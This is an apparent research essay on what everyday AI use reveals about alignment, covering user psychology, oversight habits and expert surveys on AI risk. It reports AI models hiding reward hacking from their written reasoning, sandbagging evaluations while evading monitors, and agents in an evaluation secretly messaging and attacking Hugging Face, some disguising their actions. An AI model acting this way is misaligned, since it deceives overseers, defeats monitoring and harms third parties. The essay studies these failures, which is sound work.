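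Visible failures can become rarer during training while hidden ones become more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what happened when training put pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. Google examined an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

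If the signs in the solutions count hacks accurately, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who read only the model's words would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The result comes from one small run, so it is little evidence of how often the released Gemini 4 Argon takes shortcuts. But it shows that training can remove the evidence of a fault without removing the fault. Most daily users look at finished answers, so they have even less evidence than a developer who reads the reasoning.

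The same problem makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). But Astra was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so part of the fall could come from monitors catching less of its misbehaviour. Weaker detection is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Astra was also better at staying within its limits in OpenAI's other tests. The simulation was also too small to rule out rare failures, since even a perfect result in 54,000 tasks would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 18,000.

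Everyday use would be more important as evidence if models behaved differently when tested, because users aren't running tests. When OpenAI researchers instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing. OpenAI presents this as a sign of what the model can do, since there is little evidence so far that it does this unprompted. If a future model behaved well only when tested, ordinary users might be the first to find out, but only if it also misbehaved on ordinary tasks. A model that could tell a test from real work might also be able to tell a trivial job from a high-stakes one.

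### Failures that spread

Several of these assumptions failed at once in the most serious case of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. The agents were meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

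The agents read each other's messages and built on each other's discoveries, so once a few had joined an attack, others were far more likely to follow. If each of the 1,200 had instead acted independently, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining, about one would have joined.

When failures are linked like this, a period without them is less reassuring. If 125,000 failures a year were spread evenly, there would be about 340 a day, and a company would almost certainly notice them. The company could go for weeks without a failure if the same number came in ten outbreaks of 12,500, and it would learn little from those weeks about the next outbreak.

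The failures were also concentrated in a minority of the tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. This fits the results in the first section, where coding agents cheated far more often on impossible tasks than on clear ones. Someone who mostly gives a model work it can do will overestimate how well it behaves when it is stuck.

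Ordinary users couldn't have seen any of this. OpenAI reports that the incident didn't affect customer data or how its products worked. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI itself didn't know about the break-in until a week afterwards. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and getting disallowed internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

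Even with the records, investigators could not easily tell what the agents had done. METR had over a thousand very long transcripts, so it had to rely on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" for much of the analysis. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

The incident is weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, because OpenAI had asked these agents to break into software, lowered its safeguards and set many of them tasks that may have had no solution. Generalising from such dangerous conditions to everyday tasks like email requires as much caution as generalising the other way. The incident does show that a serious alignment failure can happen at a leading company while its customers have a normal week.

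### What use at scale does show

Everyday use still provides some evidence about a model's alignment. If enough people use the model, a failure that most of them never see will reach thousands of others, and a company that collects their reports can find it quickly. A laboratory test of a few thousand tasks would probably miss it.

OpenAI argues from its own experience that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Limited use by employees exposed failures of the long-running model that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to do better on them and added a monitor that could stop a session. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low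 severity. It also found that models that improved on the new tests behaved more safely in real use.

Sheahan gives a reason to expect this kind of learning to improve. In conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 detected misaligned behaviour better and judged its severity more accurately than two older OpenAI reasoning models. If the trend continues, companies will find more of the misaligned behaviour that individual users miss. The method still works only if the conversation contains some trace of the failure, and it works best when the user reacts.

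A supporter of learning from use could also argue that big failures seldom come without small ones. If models were seriously misaligned, people who use them all day should be seeing milder forms of the problem, so a lack of such signs would be reassuring even about events too rare to observe directly. This argument is sound within limits, and the events of July fit it, since smaller signs had appeared from May onwards. But users do see milder forms of the problem, such as agents cheating on tests or exceeding their instructions, so the argument doesn't obviously favour the optimists. It also depends on the small failures staying visible, and the training run at Google suggests they may not.

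Widespread use can provide fairly strong evidence that a released model rarely causes obvious disasters in ordinary work. If a million people gave a model 12.5 billion tasks in a year and none of them encountered a particular kind of obvious disaster, the rule of three would put the rate of that disaster below about 1 in 4 billion. The rule's assumptions are never fully met, but even a limit a thousand times weaker would be far beyond what any laboratory test could establish. If today's chatbots regularly did grave and obvious harm to people who asked for help with spreadsheets, their users would have noticed.

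The record is much less useful for predicting what happens in a new setting. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents, according to a summary on LLMBase, a website about language models. Around 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. That was good evidence about those agents in that work, but four months later newer models in a different setting broke into another company.

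On 20 July, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators linked the company's own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The statement and the finding are consistent because the statement was about a model in monitored internal use, while the break-in arose from cybersecurity evaluations.

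Each user also knows only her own few thousand tasks, while a company can study billions. The insurance engineer who accepts her coding agent's changes whenever the tests pass has learned from a year of use that the agent is useful, but almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. To learn what other people's use has revealed about such failures, she would mostly have to read system cards and incident reports.

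## Why might a useful tool make its long-run risks feel smaller?

An uneventful year with a model is weak evidence about rare failures, but people may treat it as strong. Psychologists have described several habits of judgement that could cause this. Most of their experiments involved gambles, nuclear power, hurricanes or flight simulators, so applying the results to people who use AI every day takes some guesswork. The most direct evidence is about how carefully people check a coding agent's actions.

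### Learning the odds from experience

People can learn how likely something is from a description, such as a medicine leaflet, or from their own experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) showed that the two can lead to very different choices. The researchers gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two options, for small amounts of real money. Half the students read each option's outcomes and probabilities. The others saw two buttons, one for each option, and each click drew a random outcome from that option. They could click as often as they liked before deciding which option to play for money.

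In one choice, which resembles the problem of rare failures, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had to discover the odds by clicking.

Most students clicked too few times to learn much about a rare event. The median across the six choices was about 15 clicks, or about seven per button, and a 10 per cent event fails to appear in seven draws 48 per cent of the time. In the choice about losses, 12 of the 25 students who clicked saw the large loss less often than its true frequency, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. The latter share is not far from that among students who read the odds, so most of the effect in this choice probably came from not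 having seen the loss. Recent draws also had more influence. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent draws.

A daily user who judges risk by her own recent experience will act as if a serious failure she has never seen can't happen. Even if her agent wiped a folder last spring, she will give more weight to this week's smooth sessions. Heavy use doesn't correct this when the failure is rare enough, because even thousands of tasks may not include one.

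People who don't use AI learn about its failures mainly from descriptions, and in experiments people give rare events too much weight when they read about them. If users worry less than non-users, the theory therefore doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. It also explains neglect of rare agent failures better than neglect of existential risk. Humanity has never lost control of the future to an AI system, so nobody can learn the odds from experience, and users and non-users alike depend on descriptions.

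Researchers could test the idea on developers by giving them an agent with a small, known chance of ruining a simulated project. They would tell half the developers what the chance is and let the rest learn it by using the agent, then compare how many precautions each group took.

### Liking a technology

The more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they usually think it is. Among the technologies that governments allow, actual risk and benefit should instead rise together, if they are related at all, because governments tend to ban things that are very risky and bring little benefit. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people judge both risk and benefit from a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

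If so, people should rely on the feeling more when they have less time to think. The researchers asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to chemical plants. About half the students had roughly five seconds for each rating. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings, calculated separately for each item, averaged −0.37 for students under time pressure and −0.12 for the rest.

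A second experiment tested whether changing one judgement would change the other. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. One text praised nuclear power for reducing dependence on imported oil and meeting growing demand for electricity, but didn't mention accidents. After students read that a technology's benefits were high, their average rating of its risk fell for all three technologies. The effect also worked in the other direction. A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

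Many individual students didn't react this way. The texts, each meant to change students' judgement of either risk or benefit, shifted that judgement in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgement moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved in the opposite direction in 23 per cent. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a later replication with two larger studies, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit. The average effect therefore seems real, but it doesn't reliably predict what any one person will think.

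The theory predicts that a developer whose AI agent saves her two hours a day will think people are less likely to lose control of AI. The time she saves is not evidence that this risk is lower. Russell argues that a more capable system does more harm when its objective is wrong, so the time saved may even be evidence of greater risk.

The surveys of users only partly fit this prediction. A general liking for AI would explain why the heaviest users in YouGov's poll were less worried about every harm, but not why heavy users in the Annenberg survey were as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy. The experiment with the clock also suggests that someone who answers dozens of survey questions in a few minutes may be reporting how much she likes AI more than what she would conclude about its risks if she had time to think.

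### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which chance helps prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that managers learn little from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, students and NASA staff rated a project manager about as highly when the mission had narrowly escaped failure as when it had succeeded. In another, the researchers gave all participants the same data on failures but told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those participants felt less at risk and were more willing to choose the riskier option.

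The best-known case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights the gas damaged the seals, but the shuttle returned safely each time. Engineers and managers gradually accepted damage that the design did not allow for, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed soon after launch and all seven crew members died.

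However, some of the people closest to the boosters were the most alarmed when conditions changed. Years of successful flights had made damaged seals seem normal, but the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold to fly. Allan McDonald, one of its senior engineers, refused to sign the launch approval, and his boss signed it instead, according to Vice.

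Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. On PreventionWeb, the researchers call the first kind "resilient" because it makes the system seem robust, and the second "vulnerable" because it makes the system seem fragile. Expertise may not offer much protection, since Newswise reports that professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods and hurricanes.

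A developer who restores a folder that her coding agent deleted may conclude that her backups make such accidents harmless, or that she was lucky to have made one that morning. If she often draws the first conclusion, she may come to think of deleted files and altered tests as quirks of the tool. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face might reassure one person because it didn't affect OpenAI's customers, and alarm another because OpenAI took a week to learn of it. Near misses should therefore lower concern only among people who see them as proof that the safeguards work. Researchers could test this by giving AI users two accounts of the same incident, one stressing the lack of damage and the other stressing how easily damage could have occurred.

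### Checking a reliable machine less

According to *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation weakens operators' skills through disuse and leaves them to watch the machine, which people do badly. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated warning aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3 per cent. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that people are most likely to relax their checks when other tasks compete for their attention, and found the problem in experts as well as beginners.

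A developer who supervises a coding agent is in much the same position. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked permission by default before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

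A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because someone who read every request would approve about as many if nearly all of them were safe. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they were paying attention to some of what it proposed.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while an automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

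These results probably exaggerate how careless people are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no real files to lose. The people who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, so the drop to 5 per cent may overstate how much their attention faded. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most requests with the automated checker, so it had a reason to show that human approval works badly. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6 per cent of such commands, so real users could be several times as careful and still miss about half.

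*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers over a longer period. It examined 11,429 reviews of coding agents' "pull requests", which are proposed changes to a project on GitHub, by 400 people over seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while their average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

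Over time, the reviewers approved a larger share of agents' pull requests and a smaller share of those written by people, so greater leniency alone does not explain the change. In January they approved 30.7 per cent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 per cent of those written by people in the same projects. By June they approved 29.1 per cent of people's pull requests, about 10 points below the rate for agents.

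Yu and colleagues think approvals most likely rose because reviewers stopped looking as closely. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly. This argument is weak, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and the study didn't directly measure whether the code improved. In its statistical model, approval rose with the number of reviews someone had done and hardly at all with the date. But both increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. The study shows that people approved more as they gained experience, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to do so.

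### Approving more and interrupting more

People who stop approving each action may supervise in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

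A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) supports this broader view of supervision. It found that developers oversee an agent from configuration and planning through to verifying the results, and a record of approvals misses most of this work.

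The increase in interruptions is evidence against simple neglect, but it is easy to overstate. The Decoder describes the same figures more cautiously, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which need more help. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching a fault. Across all users, about a third supplied missing context or a correction, while 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares are the same for experienced users, they correct the agent or add context in about 3 per cent of turns. Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem while the agent is still running, and an agent can delete a database before the user has finished reading the command.

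Since August, the automated checker has been the default for most individual subscribers and small teams, so they see far fewer approval requests. Approval rates will be a weaker measure of how carefully people supervise their agents, and researchers will have to look at plans, interruptions and reviews of finished work.

### How daily use could increase concern

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which frequent, visible errors reduced people's trust in a model only under demanding conditions. When participants weren't confident of their own answers, an unhelpful model persuaded them 61 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 21 per cent when they were very confident and also received feedback showing that the model was consistently unhelpful. Programmers get that kind of feedback when they run a broken program, but people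 who ask about an unfamiliar illness usually don't, and neither do people whose model has hidden what it did.

Other users have adjusted their habits without an experimenter's help. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 people, found that encountering invented facts taught them to judge which answers were plausible. They often checked answers that mattered for their work or personal lives, but usually accepted answers to everyday questions. Some heavy users also worry about errors they can't see. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), the most common concern among 21 experienced users of coding agents was subtle bugs that get through review, which worried 13 of them. The sample is tiny, but it shows that people can use an agent every week without assuming that the errors they miss are harmless.

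An AI tool's errors could also make users worry less about long-run risks. An agent that forgets an instruction after ten minutes hardly looks like a system that could escape human control. A user who sees this every day may trust the agent less but also worry less about existential risk, because advanced AI seems further away.

Rapid progress should make a tool's long-run risks feel larger. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, so they have plenty of chances to see it improve. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Its success rate on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it doubled between August and December 2025. Someone who used the tool through those months might well conclude that much more capable systems will arrive sooner than they had thought.

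Seeing AI progress could make a user more worried about alignment. In the UCL survey, belief in human-level AI went together with this worry, though that doesn't show that one causes the other. As models improve, users will probably see more evidence of progress and fewer obvious errors, so they may become more concerned about what AI will be able to do and less concerned about its mistakes.

### Careless use is not low priority

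Suppose a developer approves every request without reading it. It is tempting to conclude that she doesn't take alignment seriously, but she may simply have worked out that reading isn't worth her time. Say it takes her five seconds to check a request, and one request in 10,000 would lead to damage that takes two hours, or 7,200 seconds, to repair. If she caught every one, checking would save her on average

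7,200 / 10,000 = 0.72 seconds per request.

She would spend five seconds to save less than one. If she caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous requests, as the testers did, she would save about a tenth of a second. If the agent can do permanent harm or harm other people, the calculation changes and her carelessness is a fault. But in many jobs the stakes are low. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its service for software developers appeared to be irreversible.

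Her decision depends on what one agent might do to one project this afternoon, not on what much more capable systems might do later. A colleague may read every line because he thinks the agent is stupid, and still regard talk of losing control of AI as science fiction.

Care in one part of the job doesn't even predict care in another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 202 developers, 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. The developers were also describing their own habits and may have overstated their care. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes eye-tracking research that found a gap between how reviewers intend to check AI-written code and how they do check it. If careful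 code review predicts so little about how someone approves actions, it probably predicts little about their opinion of a research field.

To find out whether the two are connected, researchers would need to measure both in the same people, for example by comparing developers' approval records with how they rank alignment research against other problems in AI. The result could go either way. Developers who click through requests all day may have stopped thinking about what an agent could do wrong. Or they may know better than most people how little protection their approval gives, which is a good reason to want agents that behave well when nobody is checking.

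## Do practitioners who know more about alignment give it more priority?

Practitioners who know more about alignment research tend to worry more about catastrophic risks from AI, but the relationship is weak, and knowledge may not cause the worry. When people hear arguments about these risks, some change their minds a little and many don't change them at all. Nearly all of this evidence is about how large people think the risk is, rather than how much research they think it deserves.

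### A survey of 111 experts

Field wanted to find out why AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent responded. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship that also funded his project.

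For his questions, he drew on 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had held with AI experts. He used Claude to extract the objections that interviewees raised to the case for existential risk, and turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The seven statements closest to alignment produced these answers:

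| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry staff (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
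| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Some of these averages come from very few people. Field's percentages for each career are consistent with a total of 86 respondents, so about 25 people probably didn't state their career. The safety researchers' averages are all whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that they come from only seven people, and the industry averages are consistent with 14 people. Even so, the two-point gap between these groups on whether catastrophic risks are overstated is far too large to be chance. But the 0.3-point gap between industry staff and academics is smaller than its standard error, about 0.35.

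Although 43 per cent of respondents thought people overstate catastrophic risks, 77 per cent wanted technical researchers to be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. They may think that newspapers exaggerate the danger but that competent researchers should still look into it. The statement that researchers should be concerned is also easy to agree with because, like ESPAI's question on safety research, it involves no trade-off.

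### Tools and agents

Field describes two clusters of belief. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who think future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think we can switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, and they want AGI sooner. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent. People who expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation are more likely to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

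These beliefs varied with respondents' views on when to build AGI. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought we should never build it.

At least a fifth of respondents held beliefs from both clusters, though, agreeing both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which leaves room for many people with mixed opinions.

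The tool view comes naturally to somebody who uses AI as a tool all day. As the claim about usefulness predicts, industry staff were the most inclined to think future AIs will have no goals of their own. But the difference between them and academics could easily be chance, and the survey measured respondents' careers, not how often they used AI. Some of the disagreement may also come from people picturing different systems. One respondent thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

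### What the experts had heard of

Field asked how well respondents knew four ideas from alignment research: the alignment problem itself, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight and coherent extrapolated volition. Instrumental convergence is the usual name for Russell's point that a capable system will try to stay switched on and acquire resources, whatever its task. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

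| Idea | Had at most heard of it | Knew a little | Knew it fairly well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The paper's abstract understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as 21 per cent, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew the concept fairly well or better. In all, 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, and some of the other 63 per cent had also heard of it.

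People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Field asked about standard machine learning concepts too, and 43 per cent of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of them had probably done it for years without using the name. Similarly, 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, although at most 37 per cent knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So at least 14 per cent seem to have accepted much of the idea without knowing what alignment researchers call it.

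### Does familiarity cause concern?

The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these terms, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents this as a finding of the survey and attributes experts' disagreement partly to their different exposure to the main safety arguments, a conclusion the survey can't support. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

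Respondents more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). This familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.05 and −0.40.

Safety researchers may be responsible for much of it. Suppose that familiarity made no difference to anyone's opinion, either among safety researchers or among everyone else. The two groups would still differ in both familiarity and opinion, and this alone would produce a correlation across the whole sample of

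*r* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *D*₁ × *D*₂ / (*s*₁ × *s*₂).

Here *p* is the share of safety researchers, *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the differences between the two groups' averages on familiarity and on opinion, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two answers. Seven people out of 86 makes *p* about 0.08. Field's averages put *D*₂ at about −1.76, and he gives *s*₂ as 1.19. The figures for familiarity need an assumption. On a scale from 0 to 4, suppose that all seven safety researchers scored 4, that everyone else averaged 1.1, and that the standard deviation was 1.3, which fits the familiarity table. Then

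*r* ≈ 0.075 × 2.9 × (−1.76) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.25.

Seven professional AI safety researchers could therefore account for the whole correlation. Recalculating it without them would be an easy way to check.

Another of Field's comparisons holds up better. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The seven safety researchers' ratings of that statement add up to only nine, so none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven were in the well-informed group, removing them would raise its share to about 21 per cent, still only about half the share among the rest. But that would leave about 19 people in the group, so the gap could conceivably be due to chance.

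Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that reading about alignment makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Someone who expects AGI within ten years may also be both more worried and more curious about alignment than a colleague who expects it in a century. In the same data, the worried respondents were slightly less familiar than the others with ordinary machine learning, so a critic could conclude that their concern comes from not knowing how the systems work. More than half of ESPAI's respondents said much the same about other people's concerns. Anyone who rejects the critic's inference as too quick has the same reason to reject Field's.

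People who know the subject deeply also disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, including about 50 per cent from Paul Christiano and nearly 100 per cent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of whom have worked on alignment for many years. The estimates of the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are about 50 per cent and zero, respectively.

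ESPAI provides a much larger sample. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9 per cent for extinction or a similar loss of power, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little about them. The researchers caution that worry may have led people to think more, instead of the other way round. The paper also reports that 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent, against 34 per cent of those who had thought little. But another table gives both groups a median of 5 per cent for that outcome, so one of the tables must be wrong.

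The difference between 5 and 9 per cent is also small compared with how much individual researchers disagree. It would be more useful to know whether the people who had thought most about the risk were more likely to rate work on Russell's problem above other work in AI.

### Five minutes of reading

The best way to separate cause from selection is to choose at random who reads what, and Field did this too. Each respondent read one of four short texts:

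- an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the text behind ESPAI's questions on alignment
- part of *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison

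Respondents rated the nine statements before and after the reading, which took under five minutes. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers found Russell's text the most plausible of the four, but it didn't clearly change their opinions either.

Field takes this as a sign that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist argument. The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual ratings typically shifted by 0.8 points up or down, a comparison of two texts would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 points or more, which would be a very large effect for five minutes' reading.

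The written comments are more informative. One reader complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and argued that the same reasoning would predict transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. Another thought the text presented a dramatic story without evidence. These readers understood the argument well enough to say which step they rejected, and knowing the term "instrumental convergence" probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

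### An hour's talk

A longer event produced a clearer change, though in a different kind of audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

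The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer. Those who had known least beforehand moved furthest:

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
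| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means very little. One would expect the smaller rise among well-informed people if they had already heard most of what Soares said.

Before the talk, people who knew more about the arguments did not give higher risk estimates than newcomers. Afterwards they gave lower ones, with a correlation of −0.25 between familiarity and estimated risk. Field found a relationship about as strong in the opposite direction. Both results probably depend on who took part. Newcomers who think the idea is silly are unlikely to attend a lecture with that title, so the newcomers at Harvard were already alarmed. Field invited people who had shown no particular interest in the subject,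 along with a few who studied it professionally.

The experiment had no comparison group, and people answered minutes after listening to a persuasive speaker who also co-wrote the study. Some may have felt they ought to shift their answers toward his view, even when answering anonymously. Few of them may have worked with AI.

The share of survey respondents who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Overall agreement had little room to rise, since it started at 93 per cent. But making this a global priority could mean banning more powerful systems, and an attendee who wanted a ban might have no interest in funding alignment research.

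### Interviews with researchers

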